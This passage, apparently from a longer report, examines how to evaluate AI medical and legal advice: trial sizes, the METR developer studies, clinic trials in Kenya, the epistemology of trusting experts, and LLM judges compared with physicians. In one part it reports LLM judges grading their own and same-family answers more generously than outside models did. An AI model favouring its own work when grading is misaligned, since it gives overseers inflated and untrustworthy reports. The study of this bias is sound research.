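The number 7.85 reflects two conventional standards. The study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power), and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference if there is none (its significance level). The bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the two rates, so a study needs many people to detect a small difference. Telling 95 percent from 94 percent, for example, takes about 8,200 people in each group.

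A clinic could compare two chatbots without anyone judging their answers, by giving each chatbot to half its patients and counting recoveries. It would have to assign the chatbots at random, because if sicker people preferred one chatbot, that chatbot would look worse than it is. It would also have to find out what happened to everyone, and people who recover have little reason to report back.

### Feedback in medicine, law and software

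The results of medical advice often appear within days and are misleading because the body heals without help, but the results of legal advice can take decades to appear. In England and Wales, a gift in a will is void if the recipient or the recipient's spouse witnessed the will. Suppose a widower writes his will with a chatbot that doesn't mention this rule. He leaves his house to his daughter and asks her husband to witness the will. It looks complete, and the daughter discovers the mistake only after her father dies 20 years later, when he can no longer correct it. If he had sold the house before then, perhaps nobody would ever have discovered the mistake.

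People can see at once whether a program works, but only for the features they try. Suppose the owner of a hair salon, who can't read code, asks an AI to build a booking page. She makes a test booking and it works. But anyone who changes the number at the end of the page's address can see another customer's name and telephone number. Even a hundred successful bookings wouldn't help her detect this flaw, because bookings work equally well with or without it. A patient's recovery is slightly better evidence of good advice, because recovery is at least somewhat more likely when the advice is good. The salon owner may also not notice if someone steals the customer list, because copying it leaves the original in place.

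### Code written with AI

Early research on AI coding tools mostly measured what was easy to see. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that found a 56 percent speedup when developers wrote a very basic web server to pass automatic tests they could see. Other studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, since an AI may write longer code for the same job. A security flaw would not show up in any of these measures.

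More recent data include failures. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review named after the practice of describing a program to an AI and accepting the code it writes, cites figures that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI. But time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and an incident is a failure or disruption in a running system.

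Bugs per developer could have risen simply because each developer produced more code. That can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request, unless pull requests also became larger. Teams may have changed in other ways too, so the figures don't prove that AI caused the failures.

Faros's figures come from teams with records that can reveal a rise in failures and developers who can review code, while the salon owner has neither. If professional teams see more failures despite reviewing their code, she has little reason to trust a page merely because it runs. However, the figures don't show how often code made by people like her is insecure.

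### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who can read every line of code may still be wrong about how much an AI helps them. Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

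| Who made the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took 48.

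The developers' own records showed the slowdown, since the researchers calculated it from the working times that the developers had reported. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, and each had only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, so one person could hardly have spotted a 19 percent difference. That explains why individual developers might have been unsure, but not why the group as a whole believed that AI had sped them up substantially.

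The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgment. With so few developers, the data are compatible with AI increasing the time they took by anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues stress that they studied experts working on large, familiar projects with high standards, and that AI may help more elsewhere. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", and suspected that the second might not be true.

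METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both results are compatible with no effect. *Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. This seems to be a misreading, since the estimate went from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less.

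METR calls the new data very weak evidence and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

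The value of advice becomes harder to measure once people depend on it, because few of them want to be in the comparison group that goes without it. A hospital that gave all its doctors an AI adviser at the same time might later struggle to run a trial for this reason.

### A symptom checker and later diagnoses

In medicine, researchers can compare a chatbot's suggestions with what a health professional later concludes. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) did this in *SymptomAI* with a symptom checker built on Google's LLM Gemini and offered to American users of the Fitbit health app. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. The app prompted them to report any diagnosis from a health professional, and prompted them again two weeks later if they hadn't yet seen a professional.

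SymptomAI's five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in 77.7 percent of cases, according to an automated rater. For each of 517 cases, two of three family physicians each wrote their own list of five diagnoses from the conversation, and the third compared all the lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI listed the reported diagnosis when a physician did not about two and a half times as often as the reverse. However, the physicians worked only from the chat and might have asked different questions.

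Breda and colleagues also randomly assigned users to five interview styles. The four that made SymptomAI gather more information were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the one that let users decide what to mention. This supports the idea from the Oxford trial that LLMs would do better if they asked patients more questions.

Only 1,228 of the 13,917 people, about 9 percent, supplied a usable diagnosis. At that rate, a study that needed 430 outcomes in each group would have to start with about 4,900 users in each. The missing cases may also include the worst errors, because someone whom SymptomAI wrongly reassured had less reason to see a doctor, and without a doctor's diagnosis the mistake was left out of the comparison. Breda and colleagues found that age, gender and type of illness were poor predictors of who reported a diagnosis, but that check can't show whether the advice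 itself kept people from seeing a doctor.

The reported diagnoses are also an imperfect reference standard. Users may have misreported them, and Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of clinical encounters result in a diagnostic error. The study also didn't measure whether anyone recovered.

Fitbit data provided some evidence that didn't depend on a doctor's opinion. The 1,546 users SymptomAI diagnosed with a respiratory infection showed, as a group, changes in measures such as night-time heart rate in the days before the conversation. That suggests many of them were ill, but it can't show whether a particular user had flu or a cold.

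### Clinics in Kenya

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, followed patients after their visits. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. The patient counts as the recipient of the advice because it affects their care, even though they never see it.

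In the earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Diagnostic errors were 16 percent less common with the tool, and treatment errors 13 percent less common. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it.

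OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians saw only the written records, and the tool alerts clinicians to gaps in their notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Penda called patients eight days after their visit to ask whether they felt better, but about 60 percent of the answers were missing. Korom and colleagues therefore treated the comparison of answers as exploratory.

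*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial whose main measure was patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
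|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 patients | 14 patients |
| Patients' median satisfaction score | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool than without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but that difference could have been due to chance. The adjustment may matter because the proportion of patients treated with the tool varied between clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment was more likely to fail at some clinics regardless of the tool, the raw rates would be misleading.

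Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits again preferred the care given with the tool. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Patients' satisfaction did not differ.

One explanation for the gap between the ratings and the outcomes is that most errors do no visible harm within two weeks. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 2 percent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The two studies covered different patients and used different measures, but the difference is still very large. About 60 percent of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up even after poor treatment. With failures this rare, even a trial of this size could not reliably detect a fall smaller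 than one from 2.0 to about 1.3 percent.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure, although the antibiotic comparison was small. Experts judged 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20 percent and ignored 23 percent. The one sign that treatment changed was a fall in antibiotic spending of about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost 4 cents.

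A tool can also prevent serious harm without affecting the trial's main result. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. But an infant sent home with an undiagnosed heart defect could seem well two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure. Deaths and hospital admissions would be a more meaningful measure, but they are so rare in primary care that Agweyu and colleagues estimate a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

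## Second opinions from experts and from other AI systems

Researchers may need thousands of patients to find out whether advice helped, but someone with a single answer can ask for a second opinion right away. The tenant with the eviction summons could show the chatbot's answer to a lawyer or paste it into another chatbot. A tenant who can't judge the first answer, though, may be no better at judging the second.

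### Trusting experts without sharing their evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) asks how it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. He answers that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert rather than the subject. For example, a tenant may know that a lawyer has handled evictions for 20 years. That is a good reason to trust her, but it isn't evidence that the landlord's notice was invalid.

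A layperson can spot the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but Hardwig thinks that confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. Patients can ask other doctors which cardiologist is best, but then they depend on those doctors too. This lengthens the chain of trust, which is sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence.

Hardwig thinks laypeople should normally defer to experts, unless they have reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and even a mediocre expert usually knows more than a layperson.

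Hardwig's account fits LLMs poorly in one respect. He treats an expert as someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and a layperson can often find out whether a person has done that. An LLM will write about eviction law whether or not its training data covered the tenant's city, so the tenant can't infer from a confident answer that it is based on any inquiry. If a second LLM approves the answer without consulting the statute, the chain of appeals to authority may never reach the evidence.

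### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Hardwig calls a layperson's trust in experts at least partly blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks laypeople can sometimes do better. He considers someone who hears two experts disagree and can't settle the question alone. Five kinds of evidence might favour one expert over the other: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track record.

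A layperson can't check most of the technical claims in an argument but can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only polish, as with a well-coached witness. This evidence is probably even weaker with LLMs, because they can fluently rebut almost anything, including a correct answer. Two chatbots criticising each other's advice will help the tenant mainly when they mention something a layperson can look up, such as the date on the summons.

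Credentials show that established experts have tested someone and found them competent. LLMs have exam scores instead, but in the Oxford trial those scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help. A company can also change the model behind a product's name, so the model someone uses may not be the one that was tested.

An adviser's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot user can find out whether the provider sells advertising. But asking a competitor's chatbot won't remove a bias that both companies share, and both may profit from answers that please users. Goldman likewise argues that when everybody in a scientific field has the same bias,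 their agreement hides it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five, although it seems odd that a layperson could assess one. He gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge the prediction now, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something about the subject. The method works for a chatbot that gives court deadlines, because the court clerk can confirm them. It works badly for advice about coughs, because most patients recover anyway.

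### When agreement adds information

Agreement may be the easiest of the five for laypeople to use, since anyone can put the same question to three chatbots. But Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so a thousand followers repeating his claim add no evidence for it beyond his own word.

He shows this with probabilities. The first adviser's opinion counts as evidence to the extent that the adviser is more likely to give it if it is true than if it is false. When a second adviser agrees, the layperson should multiply the strength of that evidence by

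P(second agrees, given that the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

If a second adviser is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence. This is true even of an adviser who often disagrees, if the disagreements are unrelated to whether the first adviser is right. A second opinion helps only if the second adviser has some chance of catching the first one's mistakes, though the two don't have to be fully independent.

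In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. An expert's agreement can give a layperson some evidence even when it depends on another source. For example, a doctor who copies her prescriptions from one handbook hasn't tested its advice, but her choice of that handbook may be a sign that it is good.

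Goldman's ratio suggests that a second opinion on AI advice is worth having only if the checker knows enough to recognise an error, does not share too many of the first adviser's mistakes, and has the facts of the case. If the tenant photographed only the first page of the summons, a second chatbot that sees the same photograph will miss whatever is on page two, while a lawyer would probably ask for that page.

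The last requirement can matter a great deal. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and either of two checkers could review them. One misses 20 percent of the errors. The other shares many of the chatbot's blind spots and misses 60 percent. Both also reject 10 percent of the right answers.

| | Independent checker | Checker with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
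| Undetected errors among all answers | 2% | 6% |
| Right answers rejected | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 47% | 31% |

Both checkers reduce the risk of a wrong answer from the initial 10 percent. But a user who wrongly believes the checker is independent will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of almost three. Testing the checker on other people's mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem, because it might catch 80 percent of the errors that medical students make but only 40 percent of this chatbot's.

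Most of the answers that either checker rejects are right, as are most of those that laypeople reject. An objection is therefore a reason to ask someone else, but not to do the opposite of what the chatbot advised.

### How closely AI judges match physicians

Researchers increasingly use LLMs to grade other LLMs' answers, and these grades can be compared with physicians'. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five LLMs answered each question. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

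All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. On these, the best AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 87.8 percent of the time. On average, an individual physician agreed with the majority of the other nine 88.3 percent of the time. The weakest AI judge, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, agreed with the physicians' majority 69.2 percent of the time.

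The best LLM graded about as well as a typical physician on the panel, but the task was much easier than checking a chatbot's advice. The answers were single words or short terms, and both the physicians and the LLMs could see the answer on the flashcard. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's advice about a lump has no reference answer to give it.

The physicians and the LLMs also differed in how often they abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. An expert who says a question is outside her field at least lets the client know to ask someone else. However, Philipp and colleagues point out that counting abstentions doesn't show whether a judge abstains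 on the answers it would have misjudged.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested an AI judge on longer and harder material. LLMs wrote second opinions on difficult published hospital cases, and six physicians scored a sample of these opinions from 0 to 3 on separate criteria. The researchers then tuned the instructions for the judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to bring its scores closer to the physicians'. The table shows the average remaining gap on cases not used for tuning.

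| What the judge scored | Average gap from physicians' scores |
|---|---|
| Plan for tests and treatment | 0.50 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 0.63 |
| Use of the available data | 0.67 |
| Choice of the most important problems | 0.70 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 |

The judge did worst on the final conclusion and safety, which probably matter most to a patient. A gap of 1.67 is very large on this scale, since a judge that gave every conclusion 1.5 without reading it could never be more than 1.5 points off. Bokov and colleagues say that the reported gaps include a penalty, presumably for scores the judge failed to give, so the true gap may be smaller. The sample was also small, and the conclusion score combined clarity, correctness and suitable caution, which may have made it hard to apply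 consistently. Still, a judge that does reasonably well on treatment plans may be almost useless for conclusions, so a single figure for how well AI judges match physicians would be misleading.

Bokov and colleagues cite other research with similar results. LLMs agreed well with human graders on summaries of clinical records, a fairly narrow task. But when five AI judges were compared with clinicians on 11 criteria, even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

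### Shared mistakes and favouritism

Philipp and colleagues also tested whether several AI judges do better than one. They excluded the two weakest judges and tried every possible panel of three, five or seven from the other seven, with each panel deciding by majority vote. On a measure corrected for chance agreement, the best panel scored 0.695 and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.694. In simple percentages, no panel beat Gemini 3 Flash.

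This result is surprising unless the judges share many of their mistakes. The five members of that panel individually agreed with the physicians between 81 and 88 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, their majority verdict would have agreed with the physicians about 96 percent of the time. A panel can outvote the members who are wrong only when they are a minority.

The overlap doesn't prove that the LLMs share gaps in medical knowledge. Some answers are hard for anyone to grade, and every judge saw the same flashcard answer, which could have misled them all in the same way. In some cases the physicians' majority may have been wrong and the LLMs' shared verdict correct. But a layperson polling several chatbots faces some of the same problems, since some questions are hard for all of them.

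LLMs may also be too generous when they grade their own work. Philipp and colleagues compared each LLM judge's marks with those that LLMs from other model families gave to the same answers. Four of the five LLMs that had written answers marked their own as correct more often than LLMs from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own as correct less often, by 4 points. LLMs were also more generous to answers from their own family in five of six comparisons.

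These gaps might reflect differences in strictness, but not in the quality of the answers, because everyone graded the same ones. A judge that was lenient with every answer would still seem to favour its own, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. The outsiders' marks weren't necessarily right either. If the favouritism is real, the simplest explanation is that an LLM that gets a question wrong relies on the same false information when it marks the answer.

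The judge in *AI Consilium*, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored its own reports. They ranked second among those of eight models, 0.03 to 0.04 points ahead of the next on the three-point scale. Even a slight bias towards its own reports could have produced that lead.

### Several specialists from one model

Users may also ask one chatbot to answer as a cardiologist and then as a neurologist. Bokov and colleagues built a more elaborate version in which a single LLM played up to five specialists. Each specialist wrote a separate opinion, and then all of them reviewed a combined draft for approval. If any objected, the same LLM, acting as a moderator, could revise the draft for up to five rounds.

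The specialists eventually agreed unanimously in 97.8 percent of 3,040 runs, but their agreement was weak evidence that the reports were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got unanimous approval in the first round for 82 percent of its free-form reports and had the highest quality scores. Qwen3-235B got it for 75 percent but ranked sixth of eight in quality. A patient who saw only that five specialists had approved a report couldn't have told which of the two models it came from. Longer discussion didn't help either, as reports approved in the first round scored slightly higher than those that took more rounds.

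The full procedure may still have improved the advice. The final reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on every criterion that could be compared, with a gain of up to 0.65 points for agreement with the facts of the case. An LLM can evidently correct some of its own mistakes when it reviews a case again. But the AI judge gave these scores, and the full procedure used far more computing than a single opinion. Bokov and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the discussion itself helped or whether extra attempts alone would have produced the same gains.

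### When an AI checker is worth using

For many people, the alternative to an AI checker is no checker. A second chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing and doesn't need an appointment. It can also check far more answers than a person can. In the German study, nine physicians marked the answers to 1,000 questions each, while every LLM judge marked the answers to all 3,800. In the invented example, even the checker with shared blind spots cut the undetected errors from 10 percent to 6 percent. A human second opinion doesn't always settle the question either. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which a second doctor changed the diagnosis or treatment, and it was not always possible to establish which doctor was right.

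The main argument against asking a second chatbot is that people may skip a better check when the two agree. Someone who would have seen a doctor may decide not to, which can leave them worse off. A well-written approval may also persuade people even when it is wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations written by an LLM made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Laypeople would be even less likely to notice such errors.

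How someone asks for the second opinion may matter too. Pasting the first answer into another chatbot can lead it to follow the same reasoning. Describing the problem afresh to a chatbot from a different company makes an independent answer more likely, though a user who left out an important fact the first time may leave it out again. A checker that looks up the statute or the medical guideline has information the first chatbot may have lacked.

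Disagreement between the chatbots is useful even to someone who can't tell which is right, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. A patient with a doctor can take both answers to the next appointment. People without a doctor or lawyer are in a harder position. Hardwig says that a layperson faced with divided experts must either suspend judgment or choose on a basis that isn't rational. A tenant who has to respond to the court by Friday can't suspend judgment for long.

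## Expert panels that rate AI medical and legal advice

The tenant could choose between two chatbots more easily if someone had found out how often each is right about evictions. Expert panels try to measure this by rating a sample of answers. Someone chooses the questions, collects the answers, hides who wrote them and writes the criteria. The experts then rate the answers, and someone decides what to do when they disagree. Each of these choices can change the result, which is partly why one panel found half of a set of AI answers problematic while another preferred the AI's answers to answers by its own members.

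### Choosing the questions

The February 2025 test that found five chatbots' reference lists faulty also assessed their advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes the test, which was published in *BMJ Open*. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects, including cancer and nutrition. Two experts on each subject rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. HealthDay reports that 124 of the 250 answers (49.6 percent) were problematic, including 49 that were highly problematic.

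The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* quotes one that asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that it has some. Such questions help to find a chatbot's weaknesses, but they can't reliably show how often ordinary users get poor advice. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the problem.

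The ratings also depended on the form of the question. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and nine were to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. The same chatbots would have looked much safer if the researchers had asked only closed questions.

A panel that asks plainer questions can get a milder result. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury, none of them potentially harmful. Those chatbots were newer and the criteria were different, so the plainer questions may not be the only reason for the milder result.

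The mix of easy and hard cases also affects the score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs were right about how urgently patients needed care 89 percent of the time. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50 percent. If 45 of the cases had been emergencies, the same chatbot would have scored 90 percent.

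Researchers can ask people to share chatbot conversations they have already had instead of inventing questions. The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 shared their conversations, on matters such as tenancy deposits, faulty goods and dismissal. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes what people asked for, but it reports no ratings by lawyers and leaves the quality of the replies to future research. People chose which conversations to share, so lawyers who rated them would still be rating an unusual sample.

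Researchers at Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* collected people's legal questions in interviews. Legal professionals rate AI answers to these questions in an online game while explaining their ratings aloud. The explanations can show whether two raters who gave the same low rating had the same objection.

The audit, the JUSTICE collection and the Stanford project all concern advice for consumers, but several of the best-known comparisons concern advice for students or professionals. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues' *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026) studied questions that first-year law students might ask a professor after class. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested AI products on 200 research questions that lawyers might face in private practice. The 70 questions in Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues' *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025)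 came from health professionals, nearly all doctors, who had asked a hospital's drug information centre for advice.

Professionals ask questions that are easier to answer well. The questions in the Vals test named the jurisdiction and told the product which kind of law to search. A tenant may not know that the answer depends on the state, let alone which facts to mention. Good scores on lawyers' questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would answer a tenant's question.

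### Whose answers the AI is compared with

Salinas and colleagues had sixteen American professors of contract law write answers to one another's questions. The professors were to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and do no research, as if a student had stopped them in a corridor. Two Google products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM could draw on the textbook that all the professors used.

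The professors then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two LLMs. The LLMs' answers beat the professors' 75.33 percent of the time. Every professor preferred the LLMs' answers overall, though one chose them only 56 percent of the time. The professors also flagged 3.53 percent of the LLMs' answers and 12.06 percent of their colleagues' as harmful to learning, but the rate for individual professors ranged from 1 to almost 40 percent.

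In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, all three raters thought the human answers were better than those of ChatGPT 3.5, and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's. But a team of doctors and pharmacists had drafted each human answer, and a senior doctor had approved it. ChatGPT 3.5 was also a much weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. We can't conclude from the two studies whether AI is better at law than at medicine, because the legal study compared a better LLM with hurried experts.

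Consumers might not otherwise get either kind of expert answer. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose among the chatbot, a website and a cousin who was once evicted. An answer much worse than a housing lawyer's might still be the best one available to the tenant.

Another limitation of comparisons is that when raters must pick a winner, one answer wins even if both are wrong. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't directly show whether the preferred answers were excellent or merely good enough.

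Vals AI avoided this by scoring each answer separately against a reference answer written by a law firm. The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69 percent. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost some points because they wrote short, direct answers that omitted parts of the reference answer. For example, when asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, they gave the definition in the statute without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18 percent. A client may well have needed the exceptions, but the lawyers would have scored higher if the law firm had written shorter reference answers.

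### Hiding the source

Researchers use blinded rating, in which raters aren't told who wrote an answer, so that opinions about AI don't affect the scores. Raters may still guess the author from the writing style, which is much harder to remove than a name.

Krichevsky and colleagues deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", showed raters the two answers to each question in random order, and asked which one the AI had written. Individual raters recognised 98.6 to 100 percent of ChatGPT's answers. These were more than twice as long as the doctors' answers, which must have made them easy to recognise.

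The raters effectively knew which answers came from the doctors, and they had some reason to favour them. All three raters co-wrote the paper, and the doctors' answers came from Hannover Medical School, where several of the co-authors work. The raters' preference for the doctors' answers is therefore weak evidence. The factual errors they found are better evidence, because another expert can check whether a dose was wrong. But knowing the source may still have made the raters harsher, as it may have for the physicians who graded GPT-3.

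Salinas and colleagues made the LLMs' answers harder to recognize by telling the LLMs to write between 50 and 108 words, the usual length of the professors' answers, and by formatting all the answers similarly. They left in words of encouragement for the student, which are common in AI text, because the professors often wrote them too. They also tested whether style could explain the LLMs' success. Longer answers won more often, but the LLMs won more often than their length, structure, readability and other measured features predicted. The rest of their advantage could come from better legal content or from a quality of the writing that these measures missed.

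If some professors recognised the AI's answers, the bias could have gone either way. Those who resented AI would have marked its answers down, so the true preference for AI would be stronger than 75 percent. Those who were enthusiastic about it would have done the opposite. Asking raters afterwards to guess the source, as in Hannover, helps readers judge whether to worry about this bias, but doesn't remove it.

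Blinding can also remove information that raters need. Vals AI deleted links to private legal databases because they would have revealed which product wrote the answer, but it kept links to public sources so that raters could check whether a cited case supported the answer.

### Deciding what counts as good

In the Vals test, accuracy made up 50 percent of the score, the quality of the citations 40 percent, and clarity and presentation 10 percent. Raters gave up to three points for accuracy, three for citations and two for presentation. An answer with no legal errors and no citations, written clearly, would score 60 percent:

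50 × 3/3 + 40 × 0/3 + 10 × 2/2 = 60

An answer that reached the right conclusion but contained minor errors of law would get two points for accuracy. With perfect citations and presentation, it would score 83 percent:

50 × 2/3 + 40 × 3/3 + 10 × 2/2 ≈ 83

These weights make sense for a lawyer, who has to cite authority in court and can correct a small error, but the tenant would be better off with the first answer.

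Hagan, in *Measuring What Matters*, asked what consumers need from an answer. Forty-six members of the public tried AI legal tools and gave their opinions, and 21 legal professionals ranked possible criteria. Both groups gave citations a low priority. Hagan instead proposes that an answer should be accurate, give the user concrete steps to take, help them feel able to handle the problem, and warn them of real risks without frightening them out of acting.

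Hagan gives withholding rent as an example of a risk. A chatbot can accurately tell tenants in many American states that they may do this if their landlord fails to make necessary repairs. But landlords often respond by filing for eviction, and tenants who have missed a procedural step often lose. A panel that checked only the law would approve this advice even though following it could lead to a tenant losing their home.

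The criteria can also conflict. Hagan argues that a slightly less precise answer may be more useful if it tells people what to do, such as one telling a tenant to respond to the court within a short time, "often 7 days". Yet her research found that the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as wrong filing deadlines. A tenant whose deadline is five days could rely on the "7 days" answer, respond too late and lose by default. Her example warns that the period may differ, but the tenant still has to find out the actual deadline.

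Even when raters agree on what to measure, a chatbot's failure rate depends on how bad an answer has to be to count as a failure. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of four chatbots' answers to patients. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 percent for Claude to 43.2 percent for Llama, but the share of unsafe answers was only 5 percent for Claude and 13 percent for Llama.

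A model's score can also rise when researchers accept more than one correct answer. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 77.3 percent of ChatGPT-5.5's responses matched the reference answer on how urgently patients with breathing problems needed care. The figure rose to 88.7 percent when the researchers also counted answers they had listed in advance as acceptable. The second figure is probably fairer, since doctors often disagree about whether someone should be seen today or tomorrow.

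A reference standard also reflects the opinions of the people who set it. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, researchers treated physicians' decisions about how urgently children needed care as correct. Nurses agreed with the physicians in 53.1 percent of cases, and ChatGPT 4o agreed with them in 76.1 percent. This shows that ChatGPT's judgments of urgency were closer to the physicians', but showing that the nurses were wrong would require knowing what happened to the children.

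### One triage test in four formats

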